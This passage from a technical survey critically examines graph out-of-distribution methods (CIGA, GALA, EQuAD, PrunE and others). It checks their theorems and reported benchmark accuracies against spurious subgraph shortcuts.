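The proof for CIGAv1 compares the correct extractor with one that replaces part of $G_c$ with part of $G_s$. The spurious parts of two graphs from different environments share no information beyond the label, so the added part contributes no shared information, whereas the missing part of $G_c$ would have contributed some. This last claim holds only if the invariant subgraphs of two same-class graphs share information beyond the label. Those of independently drawn graphs do not, so the two extractors score equally and the proof fails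 to rule out the mistaken one.

The proof for CIGAv2 has a different gap. It assumes that when the extractor takes a piece of $G_s$, the remainder loses all the label information in that piece. But spurious subgraphs are often redundant. If any few branches are enough to recognize a tree, the tree can still be recognized from the remainder after the extractor takes some of them, so returning them would not improve the objective. If $G_s$ is unrelated to the label, as in the base split of GOOD-Motif, taking it removes no label information from the remainder, so the whole graph is also a solution.

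The practical method also departs from CIGAv1's theorem, which requires the extracted subgraph to have a fixed size. The method keeps a fixed share of the edges, so the subgraph grows with the graph.

### When the spurious part is more consistent

The third condition fails in the pooled two-piece data, where $G_c$ does not match the label 25% of the time and $G_s$ does not match it 15% of the time. Two graphs of the same class have the same $G_c$ with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$ and the same $G_s$ with probability $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$. For two graphs of different classes, the probabilities are 0.375 and 0.255. The spurious piece is more similar within classes and differs more between them, so the contrastive loss, like the classification loss, favours extracting it.

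CIGAv2's inequality makes this worse because it requires that the remainder not predict the label better than the extracted subgraph. $G_s$ contains 0.39 bits about the label and $G_c$ contains 0.19, so the correct division violates the constraint and the reversed division satisfies it.

In later experiments on the three-class version, Chen, Bian and colleagues tested the CIGAv1 objective:

| Method | 0.8 for $G_c$, 0.6 for $G_s$ | 0.8 for $G_c$, 0.7 for $G_s$ | 0.8 for $G_c$, 0.9 for $G_s$ | 0.7 for $G_c$, 0.9 for $G_s$ |
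|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with an extractor | 83.8 | 83.1 | 53.4 | 38.3 |
| CIGA | 84.0 | 83.2 | 57.9 | 43.6 |
| Oracle | 84.7 | 85.4 | 84.3 | 78.4 |

When $G_c$ is the stronger signal, CIGA and the same architecture trained by ERM both almost match the oracle, so the contrastive loss adds nothing there. When $G_s$ is stronger, CIGA scores about five points higher than the ERM-trained version but is still 26 to 35 points below the oracle.

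The graph version of Colored MNIST also violates the condition, because colour predicts the training labels better than the digit's shape does. Chen and colleagues report 14.0% accuracy for ERM, 19.8% for CIGAv1 and 44.9% for CIGAv2. CIGAv2 scores much higher than the other two but still below the 50% that guessing would give on two classes, even though the validation graphs had the same reversed colours as the test graphs.

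The entropy condition doesn't guarantee that $G_c$ is the better predictor, either. The proof infers $I(C; Y) \ge I(S; Y)$ from $H(C \mid Y) \le H(S \mid Y)$, which follows only if $C$ has at least as much total entropy as $S$. For example, let $S$ consist of the exact label and ten random bits, and $C$ be a copy of the label that is wrong 25% of the time. Within a class, $S$ has 10 bits of entropy and $C$ has 0.81, so the condition holds, but $S$ predicts the label perfectly.

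### Results on Spurious-Motif

These are the test accuracies from the original paper, with standard deviations over five runs in brackets. In the last column, the node features are a second shortcut of the same strength:

| Method | Balanced | $b = 0.6$ | $b = 0.9$ | $b = 0.9$, with feature shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.5 (3.5) | 55.5 (4.8) | 49.6 (4.6) | 41.4 (3.3) |
| ASAP | 64.9 (13.8) | 64.9 (10.6) | 57.3 (14.5) | 50.5 (4.9) |
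| CNC | 70.4 (2.6) | 66.8 (9.4) | 50.3 (10.7) | 41.6 (1.9) |
| CIGAv1 | 71.1 (3.6) | 63.2 (9.6) | 51.8 (7.3) | 49.0 (9.9) |
| CIGAv2 | 77.3 (9.1) | 69.3 (3.1) | 63.4 (7.4) | 54.3 (5.4) |
| Oracle | 88.7 (0.2) | 88.7 (0.2) | 88.7 (0.2) | 88.7 (0.3) |

ASAP is the pooling network that selects part of the graph without any invariance objective, and CNC applies a contrastive loss to complete graphs.

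At $b = 0.9$, CIGAv2 beats ERM by 13.8 points, about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference. Its six-point lead over ASAP and CIGAv1's two-point lead over ERM are both within the noise.

The balanced column, where the training data has no shortcut, complicates the causal interpretation. CIGAv2 already leads ERM there by 17.8 points, compared with 13.8 at both $b = 0.6$ and $b = 0.9$. From balanced data to $b = 0.9$, CIGAv2 loses 13.9 points and ERM loses 9.9. When the feature shortcut is added, CIGAv2's lead peaks at 21.5 points at $b = 0.6$, but from balanced data to $b = 0.9$ CIGAv2 again loses slightly more than ERM (18.2 points against 16.8). CIGAv2 therefore learns a better classifier in general, perhaps one that generalizes better to the larger test graphs, but a strong shortcut hurts it at least as much as it hurts ERM.

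### Results on the size splits

Chen and colleagues also used the four size splits on which Bevilacqua and colleagues tested subgraph densities. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients over ten runs:

| Method | NCI1 | NCI109 | PROTEINS | DD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Densities with GIN | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| CIGAv1 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
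| CIGAv2 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Oracle | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Most of the standard deviations are between 0.05 and 0.1. CIGAv1's average lead over ERM is too large, and holds on too many datasets, to be chance, although the two hardly differ on DD. Its lead over the densities comes mostly from PROTEINS. On the other three datasets, CIGAv1 averages 0.25 and the densities average 0.23.

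Simpler methods can also do well on a single dataset. The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel compares graphs by counting neighbourhood patterns, without a neural network. It scored 0.39 on NCI1, higher than the oracle, but zero on PROTEINS and DD.

### Matching graphs to prototypes

CIGA compares each graph with the others in its batch, so the comparison changes with every batch. In *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization*, Shen, Miao and colleagues (2025) instead compare each graph with stored examples of its class. They also point out that the invariant subgraphs of two classes may differ by a single atom or bond, which makes the classes hard to separate even after a correct extraction.

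MPHIL (multi-prototype hyperspherical invariant learning) weights the entries of node vectors instead of cutting out a subgraph. One GNN computes a vector for every node, and another computes a weight between 0 and 1 for every entry of that vector. MPHIL multiplies each entry by its weight, pools the results over the nodes, passes the pooled vector through a small network and scales the output to length 1. Each graph thus becomes a point $\hat{z}$ on a hypersphere, so the vectors of two graphs can differ only in direction.

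Each class has several prototypes, which are also vectors of length 1. After each batch, a prototype keeps 99% of its old value and moves towards the training graphs of its class, with more weight on the graphs that resemble it most. To classify a new graph, MPHIL uses learned weights to find the most similar prototype in each class, then picks the class with the highest score. With several prototypes, a class can have several typical forms, such as active molecules with different functional groups.

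Besides the ordinary classification loss, MPHIL has a matching loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{match} = -\frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\sum_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}(y_i)} e^{\hat{z}_i^\top \mu / \tau}}{\sum_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} e^{\hat{z}_i^\top \mu / \tau}}$$

$\mathcal{M}(y_i)$ is the set of prototypes for the graph's own class, $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all prototypes, and $B$ is the batch size. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near prototypes from far ones. A separation loss pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

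Shen and colleagues start from an objective that penalizes information about the environment and replace this penalty with the matching loss. They interpret a match with the wrong class as a sign of interference from the environment. But the matching loss does not distinguish a stable feature from a shortcut common throughout a class. In the pooled two-piece data, a prototype built from $G_s$ would match 85% of its class, compared with 75% for one built from $G_c$, so MPHIL should have the same weakness as CIGA.

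On the base split of GOOD-Motif, MPHIL scored 76.2%, compared with 67.8% for CIGA and 60.9% for ERM. On the size split, it scored 58.4%, compared with 51.9% for CIGA and 46.6% for ERM. Gui, Liu and colleagues had reported 56.6% for ERM on the size split. The ten-point difference looks like a copying error, since their scores for IRM and VREx agree with those of Shen and colleagues. With ERM at 56.6%, MPHIL's gain over it is under two points.

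On the graph version of Colored MNIST in GOOD, MPHIL scored 41.3% and ERM 26.6%. Removing the matching loss lowered MPHIL's score to 37.9%, and removing the separation loss lowered it to 37.5%. With one prototype per class, the score fell to 20.6%, well below ERM. However, the separation loss as printed compares each prototype with others of its class, so it is undefined with only one, and this result is not a fair measure of the value of extra prototypes.

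### Selecting the part whose distribution changes least

Qiu and colleagues replace similarity within a class with stability across environments. Their invariant distribution criterion states that the distribution of the causal subgraph changes less between environments than that of any other subgraph:

$$d\big(P_e(G_c), P_{e'}(G_c)\big) < d\big(P_e(G'), P_{e'}(G')\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two distributions and $G'$ is any alternative to $G_c$. In GOOD-Motif, for example, the same three motifs appear in every environment while the bases change. Unlike IRM, the criterion does not require one classifier to be optimal in every environment, so it does not need a separate risk for each.

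The theorem behind the criterion assumes that changes of environment mainly affect $G_s$, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The inequality also can't hold for every alternative. A single carbon-carbon bond occurs in almost every organic molecule, so its distribution hardly changes, but it doesn't determine activity. In the two-piece graphs, $G_c$ and $G_s$ tie because each has two forms, and each form appears in half the graphs of every environment. The criterion can therefore work only if it is combined with a requirement to predict the label.

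Without environment labels, Qiu and colleagues cannot measure the change in distribution directly, so they use the length (norm) of the vector a GNN computes for the graph. In their experiments with ERM-trained networks, this norm was smaller on OOD graphs than on training graphs, and it fell further as they randomly rewired more edges.

They attribute this to the weight matrices of trained networks, which strongly amplify only a few directions. Suppose a layer multiplies the first coordinate of its input by 3 and the second by 0.1. If the training graphs vary mostly in the first coordinate, a typical input $(1, 0)$ comes out with length 3, while an unfamiliar input $(0, 1)$ comes out with length 0.1.

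Their method, IDG (invariant distribution generalization), keeps the top half of the edges and trains its two networks in alternation. The predictor minimizes the ordinary classification loss. The extractor minimizes

$$\text{CE}(\hat{Y}, Y) - \lambda_1 \log \|H_Z\|_2 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{comp}$$

where CE is the classification loss, $H_Z$ is the predictor's vector for the extracted subgraph and $\mathcal{L}_{comp}$ pushes edge scores towards 0 or 1. Freezing the predictor during the extractor's turn matters, because the predictor could otherwise increase the norm by enlarging its own weights.

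The norm reflects how strongly the predictor has learned to respond to a subgraph, which is not the same as how stable the subgraph is across environments. If 90% of the house motifs in the training set are attached to trees, the predictor can learn to use the trees as well. It will then amplify their features, and training will favor an extractor that keeps them.

IDG scored 82.5% on the base split of GOOD-Motif and 73.2% on the size split, compared with 63.8% and 53.5% for ERM, in three runs each. These scores are close to the 84.6% and 71.4% reported in LECI's own paper, where LECI used environment labels. The norm term seems to contribute little. In an ablation on GOOD-Motif, removing it lowered accuracy only from 77.8% to 76.1%, while ERM scored 53.5%. On Colored MNIST, removing it lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 49.6%, while ERM scored 27.8%. Most of the gain over ERM must therefore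 come from the extractor and how IDG trains it.

The term did improve the extracted subgraphs slightly. On the base split, the share of selected edges that belonged to the motif rose from 69% to 74%, and the share of motif edges that IDG selected rose from 40% to 44%.

### More than one causal subgraph

The methods so far treat $G_c$ as one piece. Liu, Li and colleagues argue in *Subgraph Aggregation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (AAAI 2025) that a label often has several causes. For example, they attribute aspirin's activity to both its carboxyl group and its ester group, so an extractor that finds only one of them misses part of the cause.

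CIGA's extractor can already select both groups, because its top-scoring edges need not be connected, but training may not reward it for doing so. If one group is enough to predict most training labels, the second adds little, and the extractor may fill its edge quota with spurious edges instead.

Liu, Li and colleagues train ten copies of a CIGA-style model from the same starting weights. Each copy sees the training graphs with different random edges missing, which forces it to rely on different parts. A diversity penalty adds up the products of the edge scores from every two extractors $g_i$ and $g_j$:

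$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( R_i + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{con}^i \big) + \beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \ne i} g_i(G) \cdot g_j(G)$$

During training, SuGAr penalizes extractors that give high scores to the same edges. After training, it averages the ten extractors' scores for each edge and keeps the highest-scoring edges as a merged subgraph. The ten classifiers each predict from this subgraph, and SuGAr averages their probabilities. A variant averages the models' weights instead, so prediction takes no longer than with a single model.

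To test this, Liu, Li and colleagues created a version of Spurious-Motif in which two motifs together determine the label:

| Method | One motif, balanced | One motif, $b = 0.6$ | One motif, $b = 0.9$ | Two motifs, balanced | Two motifs, $b = 0.6$ | Two motifs, $b = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.3 | 49.3 | 36.9 | 57.7 | 56.7 | 40.3 |
| CIGA | 63.7 | 64.4 | 53.2 | 64.2 | 53.2 | 48.3 |
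| Ten CIGA models voting | 60.2 | 61.8 | 61.3 | 76.9 | 65.3 | 54.8 |
| SuGAr | 82.8 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 77.7 |

CIGA's score of 53.2 with one motif at $b = 0.9$ has a standard deviation of 19.2, so its results vary even more between runs here than in the original paper. CIGA's 48.3 in the last column may be a mistake, because the same mean and standard deviation appear for GSAT with one motif.

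SuGAr outperforms a vote of ten ordinary CIGA models by an average of 23 points with one motif and 19 with two. These large gains do not show that SuGAr works by finding causes that a single extractor misses, because that advantage should be larger with two motifs. Dropping random edges and merging the scores may simply make extraction more reliable.

The diversity penalty is also risky when there is only one cause. Once one extractor has found it, the penalty pushes the others towards different edges, which can only be spurious. Liu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that some models may learn spurious subgraphs, so when they average weights, they start with the model that has the best validation accuracy and add another only if it raises that accuracy. This protects against a shortcut only if the shortcut is weaker or absent in the validation graphs.

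## Learning the spurious part first

CIGA selects the spurious subgraph when graphs of one class share it more often than the invariant one. Other methods exploit the same tendency by deliberately letting one model learn the shortcut, then using its successes and failures to train a model that relies on something else. These methods need no environment labels, but the designer has to assume that the spurious part is whatever a network learns most easily.

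### DisC: amplifying what is easy to learn

In *Debiasing Graph Neural Networks via Learning Disentangled Causal Substructure*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) turned images of handwritten digits into graphs of at most 75 nodes. In a fixed share of the training graphs, each of the ten digits had its own background colour. The other training graphs and all the test graphs had random colours. When 90% of the training graphs had their assigned colour, a GCN classified 29.0% of the test graphs correctly. At 95%, its accuracy was 13.5%, close to guessing. Colour is easier to learn than the digit's shape but predicts the label less well, since the digit determines the label completely in these graphs.

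Their method, DisC, trains two branches side by side. An edge mask gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1 in the causal subgraph and the rest of its weight in the bias subgraph. Each branch encodes one subgraph and has its own classifier. The bias branch minimizes the generalized cross-entropy

$$\frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct label. The gradient of this loss is $p^q$ times the gradient of the ordinary loss. With $q = 0.7$, a graph with $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its gradient and a graph with $p = 0.1$ keeps only 20%, so the branch concentrates on graphs it already finds easy. Most of these have the expected colour.

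The causal branch minimizes the ordinary loss, with each graph weighted by

$$W = \frac{\ell_b}{\ell_b + \ell_c}$$

where $\ell_b$ and $\ell_c$ are the losses of the bias and causal branches. Suppose the causal branch gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 for two graphs. If the bias branch gives it 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other, their weights are 0.13 and 0.77. The causal branch therefore learns mostly from graphs whose colour is misleading. Later in training, DisC also swaps bias vectors between graphs, much as GREA swaps its complements.

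At a colour rate of 90%, DisC raised the GCN's accuracy from 29.0% to 78.1% on digits, from 57.2% to 65.3% on fashion items and from 28.4% to 48.1% on Japanese characters. The gain on digits partly reflects a weak baseline, since DiffPool, a pooling network with no protection against shortcuts, scored 66.5%.

DisC has done much worse on structural shortcuts. *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 50.5% for DisC and 49.4% for ERM on Spurious-Motif at $b = 0.9$. The mask may be one reason, because in Fan and colleagues' formula an edge's weight depends only on the features of the two nodes it joins. Spurious-Motif's node features are random, so the mask cannot distinguish a house edge from a tree edge. Chen, Bian and colleagues also suspect that DisC works only for shifts in node features, and add that it can destroy useful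 information the network has learned. Even on their graph version of the two-class Colored MNIST, DisC scored 50.3%, which is better than ERM's 21.6% but no better than guessing.

A user can identify the feature the bias branch relies on by training a classifier on a suspect feature alone and checking whether the classifier and the bias branch fit the same graphs easily. A match shows that the feature is easy to learn, but not that it is spurious. If the functional group is the part of a molecule that is easy to learn, DisC will give the most weight to compounds in which the group is misleading.

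### GALA's algorithm on four graphs

GALA (graph invariant learning assistant), the method of Chen, Bian and colleagues, keeps CIGA's extractor and contrastive loss but changes which graphs it compares. It chooses them with an assistant, a separate model trained by ERM. Take four two-piece graphs, and suppose the assistant has learned to predict "house" from a grid and "cycle" from a hexagon:

| Graph | Invariant piece | Spurious piece | Label | Assistant's prediction |
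|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | house | grid | house | house |
| 2 | house | hexagon | house | cycle |
| 3 | cycle | hexagon | cycle | cycle |
| 4 | cycle | grid | cycle | house |

1. The assistant predicts a label for every graph. It is right about graphs 1 and 3 and wrong about graphs 2 and 4.
2. The extractor selects a subgraph from each graph, and a GNN turns it into a vector.
3. For graph 1, GALA finds a partner with the same label but a different prediction from the assistant. This is graph 2, which shares the house but not the grid.
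4. It also finds a graph to contrast with graph 1, one with a different label but the same prediction. This is graph 4, which shares the grid but not the house.
5. The contrastive loss pulls the vectors of graphs 1 and 2 together and pushes those of graphs 1 and 4 apart. If the two forms of each piece have opposite vectors, the loss is 2.13 when the extractor selects the spurious piece and 0.13 when it selects the invariant one.
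6. After repeating this for the other graphs, GALA adds the classification loss and updates the extractor and classifier. The assistant does not change.

CIGA would usually pair graph 1 with another house attached to a grid, because most graphs in the class have this form. In the pooled two-piece data, CIGA's pairs share the spurious piece more often than the invariant one. If the assistant follows $G_s$ exactly, GALA's pairs never share the spurious piece but share the invariant piece as often as CIGA's do.

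An assistant model that follows the shortcut closely makes few mistakes, and one that memorizes the training set makes none, which leaves GALA without pairs. Chen, Bian and colleagues therefore repeat graphs from the smaller group several times. On two-piece graphs, they got better results when they started comparisons only from misclassified graphs. Another variant clusters the assistant model's internal vectors to group graphs, instead of using its predictions.

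### Results on two-piece graphs

These are the test accuracies on the three-class version, with the strength of each piece's correlation with the label in the column headings:

| Method | 0.8 for $G_c$, 0.7 for $G_s$ | 0.8 for $G_c$, 0.9 for $G_s$ | 0.7 for $G_c$, 0.9 for $G_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.7 | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| DisC | 54.3 | 45.1 | 39.4 |
| CIGA | 83.2 | 57.9 | 43.6 |
| GALA | 83.7 | 76.4 | 72.5 |
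| GALA without repeated graphs | 83.7 | 62.3 | 49.7 |
| Oracle | 85.4 | 84.3 | 78.4 |

In the hardest setting, GALA beats CIGA by 28.9 points, far more than the variation between runs, and comes within 5.9 points of the oracle. DisC scores below ERM throughout, although its standard deviations of 8 to 15 points make its exact position uncertain.

The row without repeated graphs comes from Yao, Chen and colleagues, who reran GALA for their own comparison. In the hardest setting, most of GALA's lead over CIGA depends on repeating the rare misclassified graphs. Chen, Bian and colleagues also report a large drop when they remove either the repetition or the contrastive penalty.

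GALA also scored 68.9% on the graph version of Colored MNIST, compared with 15.8% for CIGA and 67.8% for the oracle. Colour is a very strong shortcut in this dataset, so an assistant model trained with ERM should rely on it heavily.

### GALA's theorem, and what the assistant's errors have to mean

Chen, Bian and colleagues prove that GALA's objective leads to an invariant classifier under these conditions:

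- The graphs follow the causal model described earlier, and every $G_c$ has the same known size.
- The training data satisfy variation sufficiency and variation consistency.
- The assistant divides the training graphs into two groups such that, within a class, the spurious subgraphs of one group carry no information about those of the other.

The objective is CIGA's, with the pair of subgraphs drawn from different groups:

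$$\max_{f_c,\, g} \; I(\hat{G}_c; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g \in \arg\max_{|\hat{G}_c^p| \le s_c} I(\hat{G}_c^p; \hat{G}_c^n \mid Y)$$

Here $\hat{G}_c^p$ comes from a graph that the assistant classified correctly and $\hat{G}_c^n$ from one it misclassified. The proof replaces part of $G_c$ with part of $G_s$ and shows that the shared information cannot increase, but not that it must decrease, so $G_c$ is one solution but perhaps not the only one. Taken literally, the formula also makes the shared information always zero, as CIGA's does. In practice, then, GALA depends on the contrastive loss comparing the right graphs.

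In the four-graph example, the contrastive loss favours the invariant piece because the assistant errs exactly when the spurious piece is misleading. Label noise can produce the opposite result. Suppose 10% of the labels disagree with $G_c$ because of measurement errors, while 22.5% disagree with $G_s$. An ideal assistant then follows $G_c$, and the graphs it misclassifies are the mislabelled ones. A graph labelled "house" that it classifies as "cycle" contains a cycle, so it never shares its invariant piece with a correctly classified house graph, but it shares its spurious piece with one 65% of the time. The graphs that GALA contrasts always share the invariant piece and share the spurious one only 35% of the time. The loss therefore favours extracting the spurious piece.

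Chen, Bian and colleagues argue that GALA also handles cases where $G_c$ is stronger, because the assistant then learns from both pieces. They measured the correlations in the two groups and found that the invariant piece remained predictive in both. GALA's 83.7% in the first column of the table supports their claim, but an extractor trained by ERM alone scored 83.1% there, so this shows only that GALA did no harm. They also tuned the penalty weight on validation graphs with a weaker shortcut, which could have favoured a harmless weight.

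If the assistant fails mainly on hard examples, such as unusually large molecules, its errors may be unrelated to which pieces agree with the label. Same-class pairs across the two groups then share each piece about as often as other same-class pairs, so GALA again favours the spurious piece, as CIGA does.

A drug company could remeasure a sample of the misclassified compounds to see how many labels were wrong. It could also check whether a classifier trained only on scaffolds misclassifies the same compounds as the assistant. Agreement would suggest that the assistant relies on scaffolds, but a chemist would still have to judge whether scaffolds are spurious, because pooled data cannot show this. If the invariant part predicted the label better than the spurious part, GALA would extract the wrong piece.

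### EQuAD: learning the larger part without labels

EQuAD (encoding, quantifying, decorrelation), introduced by Yao, Chen and colleagues, instead assumes that the spurious part of a graph, such as a molecule's scaffold, contains most of the nodes. It trains an encoder without labels by the infomax principle, which maximizes the information that a graph's vector shares with the vectors of its nodes. Under this assumption, a vector of limited capacity shares more information with the nodes by describing the scaffold than by describing a small functional group.

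Their theorem makes this precise. It assumes that a node in $G_s$ carries more information about $S$ than about $C$, by an amount between $\delta_l$ and $\delta_r$, and that the reverse holds for nodes in $G_c$. If $C$ and $S$ have equal entropy and the graph vector has suitable capacity, the vector contains only spurious features whenever

$$\frac{|G_s|}{|G_c|} > \frac{\delta_r}{\delta_l}$$

For example, if the difference ranges from 0.5 to 1 bit, the spurious part must be more than twice as large as the invariant part. The condition does not include the strength of the correlation between $G_s$ and the label.

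To test this, Yao, Chen and colleagues refitted a classifier to the infomax vectors of two Spurious-Motif datasets. Its test accuracy was below 40%, not far above guessing, so the vectors contained little usable information about the motif.

EQuAD next trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the infomax vectors. Since these vectors should contain only spurious features, the classifier's output for a graph shows how strongly $G_s$ predicts each class. EQuAD then trains a new GNN from scratch with the usual classification loss plus a penalty that compares the GNN's predictions with the classifier's outputs.

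It is not obvious why comparing the new GNN with a spurious classifier should make the GNN less spurious. Yao, Chen and colleagues give an example in which half the graphs of a class have spurious outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and half have (0.1, 0.9). They state that the best prediction is (0.5, 0.5), but this is true only for a network that cannot distinguish the two halves. A network that uses $G_s$ could match each output and reduce the loss from 0.69 to 0.33.

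The weights in the final formula counteract this. They multiply the term for each class by $(1 - s^\gamma)/\gamma$, where $s$ is the spurious output for that class. With $\gamma = 0.5$, an output of (0.9, 0.1) has the same effect as a target of about (0.40, 0.60), so the penalty pushes the network away from the class that $G_s$ indicates. The method's success therefore probably depends more on the weights than on the argument in the example.

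On Spurious-Motif, EQuAD's score fell from 74.6% with balanced data to 69.5% at $b = 0.9$, while CIGA's fell from 72.9% to 58.9%, so EQuAD was much less sensitive to the shortcut. On two-piece graphs with strengths of 0.7 and 0.9, EQuAD scored 72.0%. Yao, Chen and colleagues compare this with GALA's 49.7% without repeated graphs, but EQuAD's weights, like the repetition, compensate for the rarity of graphs with a misleading shortcut. With repetition, GALA scored 72.5%, so neither method has a clear advantage.

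EQuAD's gains over ERM on DrugOOD are uneven. Its ROC-AUC was 0.7 to 1.6 points higher on the three splits based on IC50. On those based on EC50, a measure of how much of a compound is needed to produce an effect, it was higher by 1.3 points for size, 3.1 for scaffold and 12.0 for assay. The 12.0-point gain is relative to an ERM score of 67.4, but Chen, Bian and colleagues had reported 76.4 for ERM on the same split, which would reduce EQuAD's lead to three points.

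A chemist who knows the likely cause of activity can estimate whether it occupies a small part of the molecule. Otherwise, the user needs labelled graphs in which the shortcut is weaker. If a classifier based on infomax vectors is accurate on the training graphs but close to chance on these, the vectors probably contain mostly spurious features. EQuAD also uses validation data to identify spurious features, by training several encoders and giving more weight to those with lower validation accuracy.

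### LIRS and the size of the invariant part

LIRS (2025), a successor to EQuAD, also learns spurious features by self-supervision, then separates them from the features that ERM learns. In *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared LIRS with their own method, PrunE. LIRS scored 75.5% on the base split of GOOD-Motif and 74.5% on the size split, while PrunE scored 91.4% and 66.5%.

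They attribute this reversal to the size of the motif. In the base split, the motif makes up roughly half of a graph, so self-supervised learning cannot easily isolate the base. In the size split, the motif is a small part of a large test graph. The same problem follows from EQuAD's theorem, which requires the spurious part to be larger than the invariant part, often several times larger.

LIRS works on vectors, so it does not show which edges its predictions depend on. Yao, Li and colleagues also report that tuning it involves searching nearly 100 combinations of settings. LIRS took 421 seconds to train on a small molecular dataset, compared with 133 for PrunE, but the two took almost the same time on GOOD-Motif.

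### PrunE: removing edges that do not help

Yao, Li and colleagues argue that selecting the invariant subgraph directly is error-prone. When some spurious edges predict the label well, an extractor may select them and give low scores to part of the motif. Most spurious edges, however, predict the label poorly and are easier to recognize. A method that removes only those edges may leave a few harmful ones behind, but it is more likely to keep the whole motif.

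PrunE's extractor gives each edge a probability $p_{ij}$ and samples a weight $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ from it. Training adds two penalties to the classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_e = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\sum_{(i,j)} \tilde{A}_{ij}}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \eta\right)^2\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_s = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_s|} \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{E}_s} |p_{ij} - \epsilon|\right]$$

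$\mathcal{E}$ is the set of edges in the graph, and $\mathcal{E}_s$ is the lowest-scoring $K$% of them. The size penalty $\mathcal{L}_e$ keeps the share of retained edges close to $\eta$, which is 50%, 75% or 85% in the experiments. The alignment penalty $\mathcal{L}_s$ pushes the edges in $\mathcal{E}_s$ towards a probability of $\epsilon = 1/|\mathcal{E}|$. In a graph with 40 edges, $\eta = 0.75$ and $K = 50$, $\mathcal{L}_e$ pushes PrunE towards keeping 30 edges, while $\mathcal{L}_s$ pushes 20 edges towards a probability of 0.025. The penalties conflict, so Yao, Li and colleagues give $\mathcal{L}_s$ a much smaller weight.

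Yao, Li and colleagues tested the argument against direct selection by taking each method's highest-scoring edges in GOOD-Motif graphs, one and a half times as many as the motif contains. PrunE's top edges included more motif edges than those of GSAT, CIGA and AIA, a method that trains on adversarially altered graphs. But pruning and selecting both rank edges, and $\mathcal{L}_e$ is very similar to GREA's penalty on the average node weight. The methods may differ more in how much of the graph they keep. In the experiments they ran themselves, Yao, Li and colleagues allowed targets from 5% to 50% of the graph for GREA, but none below 50% for PrunE.

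These are some of their results, with accuracy for GOOD-Motif and ROC-AUC for GOOD-HIV:

| Dataset | Shift | ERM | AIA | PrunE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD-Motif, base | covariate | 68.7 | 72.9 | 91.5 |
| GOOD-Motif, size | covariate | 51.7 | 55.9 | 66.5 |
| GOOD-HIV, scaffold | covariate | 69.6 | 71.2 | 71.8 |
| GOOD-HIV, size | covariate | 59.9 | 61.6 | 65.0 |
| GOOD-Motif, base | concept | 81.4 | 82.5 | 90.3 |
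| GOOD-HIV, size | concept | 63.3 | 74.2 | 79.5 |

The gain on the base split of GOOD-Motif is large and consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.4 over four runs, but on the size split the standard deviation is 8.6. PrunE's 16-point gain under the concept shift in GOOD-HIV is hard to attribute to pruning, because removing bonds does not change the number of atoms.

Yao, Li and colleagues also report that, in the size split, 98% of the edges in the lower-scoring half are spurious. Their recall figures imply that about 94% of all edges in that split are spurious, so choosing edges at random would do nearly as well. In the lowest-scoring tenth, 92% are spurious, which is slightly worse than random. On the base split, where about 60% of edges are spurious, PrunE's 90% is much better than chance.

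The proof that $\mathcal{L}_e$ preserves $G_c$ assumes $G_c$ is more informative about the label than $G_s$, so the theory does not cover data in which the shortcut is the stronger signal. In the pooled two-piece data, the classification loss would favor keeping $G_s$, and a tight limit on edges would remove $G_c$ first. A loose limit would keep both pieces, and the classifier could rely on the shortcut as ERM does. Another theorem bounds the difference between training and test error in terms of the size of $G_s$. It assumes that errors on spurious edges are proportional to errors on invariant edges, with the same constant in training and test, which rules out much of the shift.

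Yao, Li and colleagues acknowledge that spurious edges may survive if they correlate strongly with the label. They also warn that too small an $\eta$ damages the motif, as it did at $\eta = 0.5$ on the base split. The method, they add, does not extend directly to predictions about single nodes or to text and images. A user can check the assumption about informativeness with the single-feature classifiers described earlier, but must first name a likely cause and a suspected shortcut.

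### Shrinking features instead of removing them

Yao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization*, found evidence that the main problem may be the classifier rather than the encoder. They trained a GNN by ERM on the concept shift in GOOD-Motif, froze its encoder, and refitted only the final classifier on data balanced to remove the shortcut. After ten epochs of ERM, the refitted classifier scored 87.5%, while the original one took much longer to rise from 35.4% to 73.0%. The encoder had learned the motif early, but the original classifier gave it too little weight. Balancing the data requires knowing each graph's base, so the method is more useful for diagnosis than as a practical remedy.

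Their own method, SCARCE, trains its encoder without class labels. It first learns to reconstruct graphs from their vectors, which forces the vectors to retain both invariant and spurious features. It then adds an adversary like LECI's that predicts the environment from the graph's vector, and the encoder learns to make the adversary's output uniform. If no environments are available, SCARCE creates them by clustering the vectors of another self-supervised encoder.

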